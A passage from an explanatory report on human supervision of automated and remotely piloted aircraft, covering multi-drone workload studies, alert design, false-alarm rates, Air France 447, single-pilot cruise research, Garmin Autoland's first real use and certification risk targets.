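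If the plan stops working, the software proposes others and the pilot chooses. For instance, an anti-aircraft missile system might appear near an airfield the drones are about to attack. The display then shows two new plans next to the old one, using the same icons for each, so the pilot can compare a plan likely to destroy the target with one likely to bring the drones back.

The design is a compromise between showing everything all the time, which creates clutter, and showing only what has gone wrong. If the display shows only problems, a pilot who sees an empty screen cannot tell whether the mission is going well or the display has failed.

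Ernst and colleagues have not yet evaluated this display with fighter pilots. In earlier simulations of similar displays, airline and drone pilots accurately identified abnormal conditions, but they did not have to fly a fighter at the same time. A convincing trial would compare how well pilots fly and fight with and without drones to direct. A demonstration in which a pilot successfully sends a drone to a target would not show whether directing it made the pilot fly or fight worse.

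### How many aircraft can one person oversee?

Overseeing several aircraft differs from the other two kinds of work because each aircraft distracts the operator from the rest. Researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate the maximum number of aircraft one operator can oversee. Olsen and Wood developed it in *Fan-out* for people operating several robots. A common version of the formula uses neglect time, which is how long an aircraft performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to correct it.

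**Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1**

If each aircraft can fly unattended for nine minutes and then needs one minute of the operator's attention, the operator can look after nine others while the first flies by itself. The total is 9 / 1 + 1 = 10 aircraft.

This assumes that the operator turns to each aircraft at exactly the right moment. In reality, aircraft wait. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009) explains that an aircraft may be in a queue while the operator deals with another, or the operator may take time to respond to a new situation. If waiting adds two minutes to the interaction time, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4 aircraft.

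*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) reports reductions of about this size in a simulation. Including waiting times lowered the predicted number of drones a controller could supervise by up to 67 percent, and loss of situation awareness caused most of the waiting. Even with highly automated management by exception, the prediction fell by 36 percent. For the ten aircraft above, a 67 percent reduction would leave about three, and a 36 percent reduction would leave about six.

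The formula for four aircraft is cautious in treating waiting as if it fully occupied the operator. In each 12-minute cycle, an aircraft flies unattended, waits two minutes for help and then receives one minute of attention, so the operator spends only four minutes in every 12 attending to the four aircraft. Counting the wait as busy time is fair if the operator spends it working out what the aircraft is doing, but if they haven't noticed that it needs help, they could be helping another aircraft. A better status report would reduce waiting in both cases, so improving the display may raise the safe number of aircraft without changing the aircraft themselves.

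Displays for operating several drones often make it harder to stay informed. According to *FleetScape* (2026), many of these displays split information among camera images, panels of readings and flat maps. The operator has to combine these into one picture every time they switch to another drone.

### When two aircraft need help at once

A more serious problem with fan-out is that it uses averages. Ten aircraft that each need one minute of attention in every ten would keep an operator busy all the time if they took turns, but real aircraft don't. If each needs attention a random tenth of the time, independently of the others, two or more of the ten will need it at once about 26 percent of the time. With four aircraft, this falls to about 5 percent.

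Even those figures are too low when problems have a common cause. A storm over the destination may affect every aircraft going there, and a failed satellite can cut off the whole fleet. Suppose three aircraft must all divert within five minutes, and the operator needs two minutes for each. The third diversion will be a minute late, even if the operator had nothing to do for the previous hour.

In *Multi-UAS HITL* (2018), Rorie, Monk and colleagues measured the effect of simultaneous problems in a NASA simulator. Each drone pilot worked with one, three and five drones, for 40 minutes at each number. The drones were modelled on the large MQ-9 Reaper. The pilots sent them to circle over assigned areas, watched camera images for some tasks, and avoided other aircraft when the system alerted them. They could focus on only one drone at a time. The table gives averages for the 15 pilots whose results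 the researchers kept, though the workload ratings may include one more pilot.

| Measure | 1 drone | 3 drones | 5 drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response to one traffic conflict, drone in focus | 12.3 s | 12.2 s | 12.4 s |
| Response to one traffic conflict, drone not in focus | – | 14.3 s | 15.5 s |
| Response with two conflicts at once, drone in focus | 14.2 s | 17.2 s | 17.0 s |
| Response with two conflicts at once, drone not in focus | – | 30.5 s | 28.1 s |
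| Extra time spent circling after the assigned time | 16 s | 76 s | 211 s |
| Workload rating | 32 | 66 | 76 |

When conflicts came one at a time, pilots responded almost as quickly when handling five drones as when handling one. When two drones had conflicts at the same time, pilots took about twice as long to respond to the one not in focus as they would have if it were the only conflict. The alert in these cases came about 55 seconds before the drone would get too close to the other aircraft, and pilots used roughly half of that time before sending a command.

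The pilots still usually succeeded. They were responsible for only three losses of the required separation, all minor. A slow response caused only one of these, which occurred with five drones. However, these results exclude one pilot who was exceptionally slow and lost separation unusually often. Excluding that pilot is reasonable when estimating a typical response, but a company operating drones would have to plan for such pilots too.

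The extra circling time suggests that work without an alert gets delayed. Traffic alerts came with a spoken warning, but only a stopwatch on the screen showed how long a drone had been at its task. With five drones, the pilots still dealt with traffic promptly but left drones circling for an average of three and a half minutes too long. The stopwatch did little to help pilots who were busy with four other drones, though they may have been sensibly prioritizing traffic, which was more urgent.

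In another NASA study, reported in Aerospace America, researchers at Langley Research Center showed operators mock-ups of a display with ten aircraft. The operators said that ten aircraft would leave them much less attention for the rest of the control station, and the researchers thought that going from four to ten would fundamentally change the job. A consultant who heard the presentation took four as a practical limit. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said more cautiously that the number depends on what the operator has to do. His caution seems right, because operators' opinions about a still picture can't establish how many moving aircraft a person can handle.

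*GURU* (2026) describes field studies for a US military research programme in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. The robots could evidently do a great deal without help, but the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly passed the threshold for overload. An average would have hidden these periods.

### Sharing aircraft between operators

Letting several people share a larger fleet can help when problems occur simultaneously. Suppose two operators have six aircraft, each of which again needs attention for a random tenth of the time. If each operator is responsible for three, then about 5.5 percent of the time at least one operator will have two or more aircraft needing help at once. If either operator can help any aircraft, an aircraft has to wait only when three or more need help at once, which happens about 1.6 percent of the time.

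The calculation leaves out the time an operator needs to learn about an unfamiliar aircraft. Someone who takes over a colleague's aircraft during a fault needs the same summary as someone returning from other work. They also need to know what the colleague has already tried and what the colleague has told the controllers. If they spend two minutes finding out, much of the benefit disappears.

A working group sponsored by NASA is studying these arrangements. Aptima (2026), the company that runs its meetings, says the right number of operators depends on the traffic, the size of the area and the operator's role as well as the number of aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* (2026) reports that one subgroup is examining roles and handovers, while another is developing simulations of when people need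 to intervene. Aptima says researchers could run such simulations thousands of times, which would give rare combinations of problems a chance to occur.

Routine voice contact with air traffic controllers may also make it harder for one person to operate many aircraft at once (NASA, 2025). Someone operating three aircraft in different areas may have to listen to three radio frequencies, but can speak on only one at a time. A controller waiting for an answer cannot see that the operator is busy with another aircraft.

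US rules for small civil drones allow one person to control only one aircraft at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver. Skydio reports that the Las Vegas police received approval in September 2025 for one pilot to oversee up to four of its drones, the New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026, and 12 more police and sheriff's departments followed. These approvals cover particular organisations and drones, and do not mean that one person can safely oversee four passenger aircraft.

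### The Wisk and NASA simulation of July 2026

Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing a four-passenger air taxi with no pilot aboard and wants one supervisor on the ground to oversee three aircraft. Wisk (2026) announced on 15 July that it had tested this arrangement with NASA in a simulation that connected Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, California, to a full-scale airport simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The simulated aircraft followed existing instrument routes between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport, alongside conventional traffic.

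Air traffic controllers used their normal tools and procedures and spoke directly with Wisk's supervisors, so the test included the voice contact that NASA considers a potential barrier. The scenarios covered routine flights and problems, some of which Wisk describes as worst cases. The researchers measured how quickly supervisors answered controllers, how long tasks were delayed, and how well supervisors understood the situation. They also measured workload with two questionnaires: NASA's Task Load Index, which Rorie and colleagues also used, and the Bedford scale, on which people rate their spare capacity.

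These are suitable measures, but Wisk's announcement gives no results for any of them. Wisk calls the simulation a milestone that "substantiates the feasibility" of one supervisor for three aircraft, without giving response times, workload scores or the number of supervisors who took part. Two news reports from late July, AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous eVTOL Aircraft Flight* (2026) and a shorter one by AVweb, contain no figures either. AIN notes that Wisk did not say when it might move from the simulator to real flights.

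Wisk also has a commercial interest in the answer. Erick Corona, its head of system and operations integration, said that proving one supervisor can manage several flights was "paramount" to making air taxis affordable. Wisk's aircraft should need less attention than the drones in the 2018 experiment, where workload ratings were twice as high with three aircraft as with one. The company may well have good results, but nobody outside the project can check them until it publishes the figures.

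The most useful figures would be the response times when two or three aircraft had problems at once. If each of three aircraft needed attention for a random tenth of the time, two or more would need it together for only about one minute of a 40-minute session, so researchers who want to study such moments have to create them deliberately. Wisk does not say how many of its three aircraft had problems at the same time.

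## What happens when the system raises an issue

Suppose the company operating the cargo aircraft has installed a system that detects falling oil pressure. Forty-five minutes into the flight, the system detects a drop while the operator is planning the next day's loads. How much the operator has to do depends on which of four messages appears on the screen.

| Message | Example | What the operator must do | If nobody answers |
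| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I have handled this" | Oil pressure low; the aircraft is diverting to the nearest runway | Read it and check the result | The diversion continues |
| "Approve this or I will act at this time" | The aircraft will divert to the nearest runway at 10:46 unless the operator objects | Check one plan before the deadline | The aircraft diverts at 10:46 |
| "Choose between these options" | A runway 8 miles away, or one 20 miles away with a mechanic | Compare the plans and pick one | Nothing, unless the designer has set a default |
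| "Take over" | Automatic navigation has stopped | Work out the situation, then control the flight until it lands | Possibly nobody is controlling the flight |

A request to take over demands the most from someone who was not watching, because the work continues after the first decision. Nobody can fly an aircraft by hand over a satellite link, so the operator could only give it a new goal, which the automation would still have to be able to reach.

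If a system displays "Approve this or I will act", silence counts as consent, even if the operator is silent because they have left the room. The message is therefore safe only if the proposed action is safe without anyone checking it.

Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues describe similar differences as levels of automation in *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*. At one level, the machine can act with a person's approval. At the next, it acts without approval and informs the person, who may intervene. At a still higher level, the machine involves the person only when it decides to, for example because its performance has dropped below a set threshold. "Approve this or I will act" falls between the first two levels, because the system asks for approval but will act without it. In the framework, the division of work depends on how urgent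 the problem is, how many aircraft each pilot has, and whether the command link is working. The same aircraft may therefore need different messages for different problems.

### Notice, understand, decide, act, confirm

In an earlier example, the cargo operator had one minute to order a diversion. That minute might divide as follows, with a fifth step added at the end.

| Step | What the operator does | Illustrative time |
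| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Hears the alert and ends a telephone call | 10 s |
| Understand | Reads what is wrong and where the aircraft is | 20 s |
| Decide | Picks a runway | 20 s |
| Act | Enters the command | 10 s |
| Confirm | Sees the aircraft turn towards the runway | 15 s |

Designers can easily forget the last step, which is checking that the right aircraft received the command. The link may drop the command, or an operator with six aircraft may have sent it to the wrong one. In either case the operator has to act again, so a time limit that allows only one attempt is too short.

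When the system reports "I have handled this", the operator still has to notice, understand and confirm the action, but a delay of a few minutes does little harm if the system's action was sound. "Approve this or I will act" may save the operator less work than it appears to, because checking whether a runway is suitable can take as long as choosing one. An operator with 20 seconds left will probably just press "approve".

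### Forty-five seconds or four minutes

Two aircraft closing at 400 knots from 5 nautical miles apart will meet in 45 seconds. Suppose one can avoid the other by climbing 500 feet at 1,500 feet per minute. The climb takes 20 seconds, so it must begin within 25 seconds.

Drone pilots in NASA's 2018 simulation took about 12 seconds to deal with a single conflict, which would leave 13 seconds to spare. They needed about 30 seconds for the second of two simultaneous conflicts, and with that delay the climb would end five seconds after the aircraft met. Those pilots were already at their controls and working with the drones, so someone on the telephone would probably be slower. An aircraft whose operator may look away needs to avoid traffic by itself and report it afterwards.

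The oil pressure alert allows more time, perhaps four minutes before the engine stops, but waiting may still take the aircraft farther from the best runway. At 150 knots, it travels 2.5 nautical miles every minute. The system could turn towards that runway at once and then prompt the operator to approve the landing. If the alert proves false, the turn will have delayed the flight by a few minutes.

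| Issue | Time available | Suitable message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another aircraft 5 miles away, closing at 400 knots | 45 seconds | "I have handled this" |
| Falling oil pressure | Perhaps 4 minutes | "I have turned towards the runway; approve the landing or I will land" |
| A headwind that will make the delivery late | 15 minutes | "Choose between these options" |
| An approach that the operator must supervise | Known before take-off | "Take over", with several minutes' notice |

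For now, an aircraft that turns automatically has to alert the air traffic controller as well as the operator. JARUS's *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) notes that aircraft now need a clearance from a central source for every change, and proposes moving from this "management by permission" to management by exception.

### Warnings, cautions and advisories

US design rules for large aeroplanes sort alerts by how soon the crew must be aware of a problem and respond to it. A warning, shown in red, requires them to know and act immediately. A caution, shown in amber or yellow, requires them to know immediately and act later. An advisory, shown in any colour except red or green, covers something they must know about and may need to act on later. Warnings and cautions must get the crew's attention through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing.

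On the cargo aircraft, a stopped engine would call for a warning. A failed backup radio might call for a caution, and a forecast that link coverage will be weak might call for an advisory.

The categories show how urgent a problem is but not how many seconds remain. The amber battery message that misled the three pilots in Martos and Duerksen's simulator might have worked with a countdown beside it, if the system could estimate the time reliably.

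The category also does not determine which of the four messages to send. A red alert can report that the aircraft has already climbed to avoid another aircraft. The operator needs to know this promptly, if only to avoid sending a command that cancels the climb.

### Why only one alert in 11 may be real

Suppose the cargo aircraft has one real issue in every 1,000 flight hours and one false alert in every 100 hours. If the system detects every real issue, the operator gets one real alert and ten false ones in 1,000 hours, so only about 9 percent of alerts are real.

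Changing either rate changes how much an alert means.

| Real issues | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 per 100 hours | 1 in 11 (9%) |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 in 2 (50%) |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 per 10,000 hours | 10 in 11 (91%) |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 1 per 100 hours | 1 in 101 (1%) |

The last row represents an aircraft with a much more reliable engine and the original alarm. The improved engine makes the alarm less believable, so the alarm has to improve too.

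Someone who oversees ten aircraft monitors 1,000 flight hours in 100 hours of work. That person gets an alert about every nine hours, roughly one per shift, and a real one about every two and a half weeks. By the time a real one comes, they will probably have learned to finish what they are doing before checking an alert.

Ignoring alerts that are usually false is understandable, but it can be an expensive habit. Suppose a needless diversion costs $2,000 and ignoring a real oil leak costs a $1 million aircraft. If one alert in 11 is real, ignoring an alert costs about $91,000 on average. The operator should therefore divert every time, even though about ten of every 11 diversions will be needless. This is hard to keep doing, especially when a manager asks about the needless diversions.

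Some alerts are accurate but useless, such as a traffic alert about an aircraft that has already turned away. Engineers call these nuisance alerts, and they damage trust much as false alerts do. An alarm that is nearly always right can instead make the operator complacent. When it does give a false alert, the operator may divert without checking other readings, such as the oil temperature.

One remedy is to require a second sign before sounding the alarm. If the system waits for the oil temperature to rise as well as the pressure to fall, a single faulty sensor can't trigger the alarm. But the temperature may take a minute to rise, which uses up one of the four minutes available. An approach that loses less time is to begin with an easily reversed step, such as turning towards a runway, and wait for the second sign before committing to land.

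A system that acts by itself still has false alarms. At the original rates, it would make ten needless diversions for every necessary one.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 shows what can happen when automation suddenly returns control to the pilots and many alerts follow. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. About eight minutes after the captain left the cockpit to rest, with two co-pilots at the controls, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, reconstructed what followed in its 2012 final report.

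The aircraft was still flying normally. If the pilots had kept roughly the same pitch and power, it would have continued to do so until the speed readings returned about a minute later. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

The pilots immediately noticed that the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilot flying announced that he had the controls, but they did not understand what had happened. The screen listed several consequences of the fault, including the disconnected autopilot and the loss of some flight protections, but no message identified the underlying problem, unreliable airspeed. The pilots remarked that they had lost the speeds but never began the unreliable airspeed procedure.

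A stall warning later sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. When the measured speed became very low, the computers rejected the data and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. The pilot was right to lower the nose, but doing so made the data valid again and restarted the warning, so the correct action seemed wrong.

The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and neither colleague could explain what was happening. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people aboard.

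The handover did not make the accident inevitable, since other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control. But it gave the crew the most demanding of the four messages when their information was worst. The automation could perhaps have held pitch and power steady while displaying "Airspeed unreliable; take over within 60 seconds". This is easy to propose in hindsight, and holding steady would be dangerous if the aircraft were already climbing too steeply, but a minute of steady flight would have given the pilots time to understand the problem before they had to act.

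### Waking a pilot who is asleep

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot sleep during part of the cruise while the other flies alone. They call this "extended minimum-crew operations", and it could reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights. EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to find out whether it could be as safe as having two pilots on duty throughout.

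*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines literature reviews, industry interviews, a large pilot survey and two simulator experiments. It compares one-pilot and two-pilot cruise in scenarios such as engine failure, smoke and a sick passenger.

A central concern was sleep inertia, the grogginess and poor thinking that follow waking. Earlier research suggested that it could last up to 35 minutes. EASA's guidance already lets a pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, but the pilot must then have 20 minutes to recover before taking control. Under the proposal, one pilot would be alone at the controls for about two to two and a half hours at a time.

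In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”*, Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025) describe what happened when crews had to handle an emergency soon after one pilot woke. They had planned for ten crews to fly both versions of the experiment, but could recruit only five in ten months, so each crew flew one version. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep. The captain flew an A320 simulator while the first officer slept in the other seat.

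For three crews, a controller reported after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. Three minutes later an engine caught fire. The other two crews completed the full two and a half hours and faced the same problems later, when the first officer had been awake for about an hour. The table gives the average time in minutes from the fire warning to each action.

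| Action | First officer just woken (3 crews) | First officer awake for about an hour (2 crews) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce the engine to idle | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Press the fire button | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Release the second extinguisher | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Clear the fire warning | 6.1 | 2.3 |

The crews with a newly woken pilot were about as fast as the other crews until the last step, which is not urgent. They were slower at that step, but one crew that took 11 minutes accounts for much of the difference.

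This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the times were measured for the crew as a whole. One of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work as best he could. The researchers add that sleep inertia usually affects accuracy more than speed. The two woken pilots whose sleep they could measure had also woken from light sleep, nearly four minutes before the fire started. A pilot woken from deep sleep by the fire alarm might do much worse.

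Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone as their colleagues rested, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Some of this fatigue may have come from the early start and from not having their usual coffee. Captains were reluctant to wake their colleagues, even when they quickly recognised that the closed airport required it. One slowed his work to give the first officer time to wake up.

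*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the project's other experiment, which examined workload, situation awareness and decision making during normal flight and failures in an A350 simulator. One pilot, flying alone during a medical emergency in the cabin, at first chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected this after the other pilot returned. Pilots who called their colleague early in the emergency had less work than those who waited. Most participants found it hard to leave a newly woken colleague out of decisions for a fixed recovery period.

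Some problems leave no time for recovery. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen can typically act usefully for 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, realise what was happening and put on a mask in that time. Rutten and colleagues were unsure whether this was possible, and assumed that the aircraft would start its emergency descent automatically.

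The awake pilot might also be the one who is incapacitated. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated (range: 30 seconds to four minutes). The researchers found no instrument that could detect this as well as the pilots did. *Aeromedical concerns about extended minimum crew operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns about unreliable sensors. It adds that research on long flights with extra crew cannot predict how alert pilots would be in these operations.

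The final report concluded that nobody can currently show that one-pilot cruise is as safe as normal operations. The main obstacles were detecting incapacitation, checking decisions without a second pilot, and sleep inertia. This does not prove that one-pilot cruise is dangerous, and a later assessment could reach a different conclusion, because manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to replace the second pilot.

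### When nobody can answer

If the command link fails, none of the four messages reaches the operator. Sakakeeny and colleagues point out that the aircraft then has to operate safely by itself, whether or not anyone intended it to be autonomous. The operating company therefore loads a fallback action, called a lost-link procedure, in advance. The aircraft may continue along its route for some minutes, climb to recover the signal, fly to an agreed waiting point, or land. It also sends controllers a radar code indicating that it has lost its link, and they need to know which of these actions it will take.

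The cargo aircraft needs one rule for how long to wait before diverting when it loses its link, and a separate rule for when it loses the link and has another problem. Its link was expected to be weak from 11:05 to 11:11, so a procedure that diverted it after 30 seconds without a signal would divert it unnecessarily. Waiting ten minutes would avoid this, but would be far too long if the engine began to fail at 11:06.

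A fallback can also go out of date. "Return to base" is a poor plan if a storm has since reached the base, so the operator or the system has to update the plan during the flight, while the link still works. The landing place must also suit the equipment. An aircraft that needs a direct radio signal from its pilot to land, as in one of Sakakeeny and colleagues' examples, can use only airports with a pilot or relay station.

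Automatic ground-collision avoidance works within an even shorter time limit. On the F-16 fighter, a computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. It waits until the last moment when recovery is possible so that it doesn't interfere with pilots flying low on purpose. It works even when the pilot is unconscious, as can happen in a hard turn, because it needs no response from the pilot. Once the aircraft is safe, the pilot can take control again.

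FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes three ways an emergency automatic landing system can start. A pilot or passenger can press a button. The system can also detect erratic flying, steady the aircraft and check whether the pilot responds, or it can make the same check after an automatic emergency descent. If the pilot doesn't respond in either case, the system takes control. It then broadcasts a distress call, pauses for 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic, and announces the airport, runway and time of landing.

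An ordinary autopilot has no fallback for when the pilots stop responding. In one case, a business jet's autopilot flew it past its destination and on for nearly an hour before it crashed in Virginia (AIN, 2025). Fighter pilots who intercepted the jet saw someone slumped and motionless in the cockpit. The NTSB thought loss of cabin pressure had probably incapacitated everyone aboard.

### The King Air landing in Colorado

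On 20 December 2025, Garmin's emergency landing system, Autoland, made its first landing in real use. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports the event and includes a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. Two pilots were flying the twin-engine King Air from Aspen without passengers. As they climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure, and both put on oxygen masks.

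The emergency descent mode started automatically, followed by Autoland. The system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, flew there and announced its plans by radio. It lowered the flaps and landing gear, landed, braked to a stop and shut down the engines. Good Morning America (2025) quotes an FAA statement that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that the emergency system "was activated".

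The crew could apparently have flown the aircraft themselves. Chris Townsley, the company's chief executive, said that they were not incapacitated and were ready to resume manual control if the system malfunctioned. Niles reports in *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over* that they remained alert throughout and needed no medical treatment. Townsley said they left the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. He added that the system is all-or-nothing, so the pilots could not use part of it and do the rest themselves.

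Most of this account comes from the company, which had reason to defend its crew. A pilot in another aircraft gave it some independent support, telling AIN that he had heard someone, apparently wearing an oxygen mask, report a loss of cabin pressure on the emergency frequency. That suggests at least one pilot was conscious early on, but it does not show that both could have landed safely. According to AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*, the NTSB was still deciding after the event whether it met the criteria for an investigation.

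Autoland's radio message nevertheless announced "pilot incapacitation", which the system could not verify. According to The Air Current, Autoland also starts after sustained use of the emergency descent mode, which is apparently what happened here. According to the FAA's description, it would first have checked for a response from the pilots. It is unclear whether they missed that check or deliberately let it run out, but in either case the system treated the lack of a response as incapacitation.

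Because of the false message, the tower controller believed the King Air had no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and told another pilot that the airport was closed. That was a reasonable response to the information he had. A message such as "no response from pilot" would have been accurate and just as urgent, and a button for "crew conscious, automatic landing continuing" would have let the crew give the controller more information.

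Even so, acting on a mistaken assumption was much safer here than doing nothing, because the same sequence would probably have saved the pilots if they had lost consciousness. Walsh (2026) reports in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* that by October 2026 the system was on more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models. But Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still counted only one recorded activation in real use. One successful landing shows that the system can work outside a test, but it is too little evidence to estimate how often it would.

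### When the system does not know

All of these messages, and most fallback actions, depend on the system detecting a problem. Suppose someone on the ground spoofs the cargo aircraft's satellite navigation by transmitting false signals, and the receiver accepts them. The aircraft calculates that it is on its route and corrects any apparent error, but it is drifting towards high ground. The operator's map also shows it on its route, and no alert sounds.

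Rutten and colleagues list this kind of failure among the hardest to detect, because the data are wrong but look plausible. They say detection depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness. That makes detection unreliable if the operator is allowed to look away, and even an attentive operator may have only the same false map to go by.

A second measurement helps to reveal an error if it comes from a different source. Three satellite receivers might all accept the same false signal and give the same wrong position. An inertial navigation system works out position from the aircraft's own movements, without satellite signals, so its position would begin to differ from theirs. The computers on Air France 447 detected a problem because the speed readings became inconsistent. If ice had produced the same wrong value in every probe, comparing them would not have revealed the error.

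Even a very good detector misses some issues. If it catches 99 percent of them, and each aircraft has one issue per 1,000 flight hours, one issue goes undetected every 100,000 hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft flying 2,000 hours a year each would have two undetected issues a year. Nobody at the company would know about them until something else went wrong.

Scheduled check-ins can catch some of these failures if they use outside information. An operator who asks a controller where radar shows the aircraft may discover that the map is wrong. But if the controller's display uses the position the aircraft broadcasts, it will show the same mistake. Asking every ten minutes is also too slow if the aircraft will reach the high ground in six. In that case, only a separate sensor on the aircraft, such as a radar altimeter measuring height above the ground, could detect the danger in time.

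## What the system must do when nobody is watching

A radar altimeter that warns of high ground does a job that pilots used to do by looking out of the window. When an operating company lets an operator look away, many other jobs of this kind need something else to do them. The case for giving them to the system has three premises:

1. The operator is no longer in the control loop for a task and is not watching it.
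2. Someone who is not watching cannot catch failures that are fast or silent.
3. The acceptable risk does not rise because the operator has looked away.

If all three are true, the system must either prevent those failures or detect and handle them. This work is the safety burden, and it exists whether a person or a machine does it.

### Do the premises hold?

Operators usually leave the control loop for some tasks and stay in it for others. The cargo operator no longer steers or follows the route, but still decides whether a late delivery is worth making. If forecasters expect fog at the destination in two hours, the operator has plenty of time to read the forecast and choose another airport. The system therefore takes over some tasks and can leave the operator the slow problems that they will notice anyway.

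An alert can bring the operator back when a failure is fast and silent, but it can sound only after the system has detected the failure, so detection is already the system's job. The operator can still handle the failure if there is enough time. Falling oil pressure may leave enough time, but a converging aircraft does not.

People may also be better monitors than the premise suggests. Neogi and colleagues point out that the often-cited Fitts report on dividing work between people and machines said only that people are poor passive monitors. Redesigning the job of someone who is supposed to watch might therefore improve their monitoring, but it wouldn't help an operator who is busy with tomorrow's loads.

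One objection to the premise about risk is that some flights can accept more of it. The FAA's safety continuum principle supports this objection, as it calls for the rigour of the safety case to match the acceptable risk of the operation. Martos and Duerksen give the example of a medium-sized drone that could kill several people if it crashed in a city, while a larger one might hurt nobody if it crashed on farmland. The cargo aircraft can reasonably have a looser safety target than an air taxi because it has nobody aboard.

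But that target depends on who is aboard and who is underneath, so it does not change when the operator isn't watching. A regulator might accept more risk to get blood to a remote hospital, but it should make that decision openly rather than let a change in an operator's duties raise the risk unnoticed.

The conclusion also depends on defining "the system" broadly. A radar on the ground could detect other traffic, or the company could keep the aircraft over water, where a crash would hurt fewer people. The FAA counts ground stations and outside service providers as part of the aircraft system and wants one integrator to take responsibility for the whole.

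### How certification ties severity to probability

In certification, the worse the result of a failure, the rarer the failure must be. The FAA's rule for small aeroplanes requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", hazardous ones "extremely remote" and major ones "remote". For airliners, long-standing guidance attaches approximate numbers to these terms.

| Severity | Typical result | Highest acceptable rate |
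| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |

Analysts can give credit for pilot action when they choose a failure's category. According to Neogi and colleagues, analysts describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure and how the failure would affect the crew, other people aboard and the aircraft. A separate human-factors team does the analysis behind these descriptions.

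Suppose a fault pushes the aircraft's nose down, and the crew could correct it with one switch. Analysts may class the fault as major if they assume the crew will do so, but if they assume nobody will, it is catastrophic and must be 10,000 times rarer. Assuming the crew will respond can therefore save the manufacturer a lot of engineering work. The FAA acknowledges that traditional methods of assessing failures do not consider the range of ways pilots behave.

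### What a monitor is worth

Credit for pilot action can also be a number:

**Accident rate = failure rate × share of failures missed**

Suppose that once in every 100,000 flight hours, a failure occurs that will destroy the aircraft unless someone corrects it. If a watching pilot corrects 90 percent of these failures, the accident rate is one per million flight hours. The table shows the results at other correction rates for a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 2,000 hours a year.

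| Failures caught | Accident rate | Accidents in the fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 hours | One every five years |
| 75% | 1 in 400,000 hours | One every two years |
| 50% | 1 in 200,000 hours | One a year |
| None | 1 in 100,000 hours | Two a year |

If the company no longer has the pilot monitor the system, the system has to reach one in a million by itself. The designer could make the failure ten times rarer, or add automation that catches and handles 90 percent of the failures. The designer could also combine the two, for example by halving the failure rate and catching 80 percent of the remaining failures.

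If pilots catch only half of the failures, the earlier figure of one in a million was too low by a factor of five, and the actual figure is one in 200,000. The 747 pilots missed a quarter of their call-outs, which is a reason to check such figures, though missing a call-out is not the same as missing a failure. The automation should still have to meet one in a million, because the regulator approved the aircraft on the understanding that it met that figure. A company might argue that its automation need only match what pilots achieved, but that would make the original mistake permanent.

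### When failures are not independent

The formula works only if it uses the miss rate for this failure in the conditions that produce it. An assessor who uses a catch rate from ordinary flights assumes that the cause of the failure doesn't also make it harder to catch.

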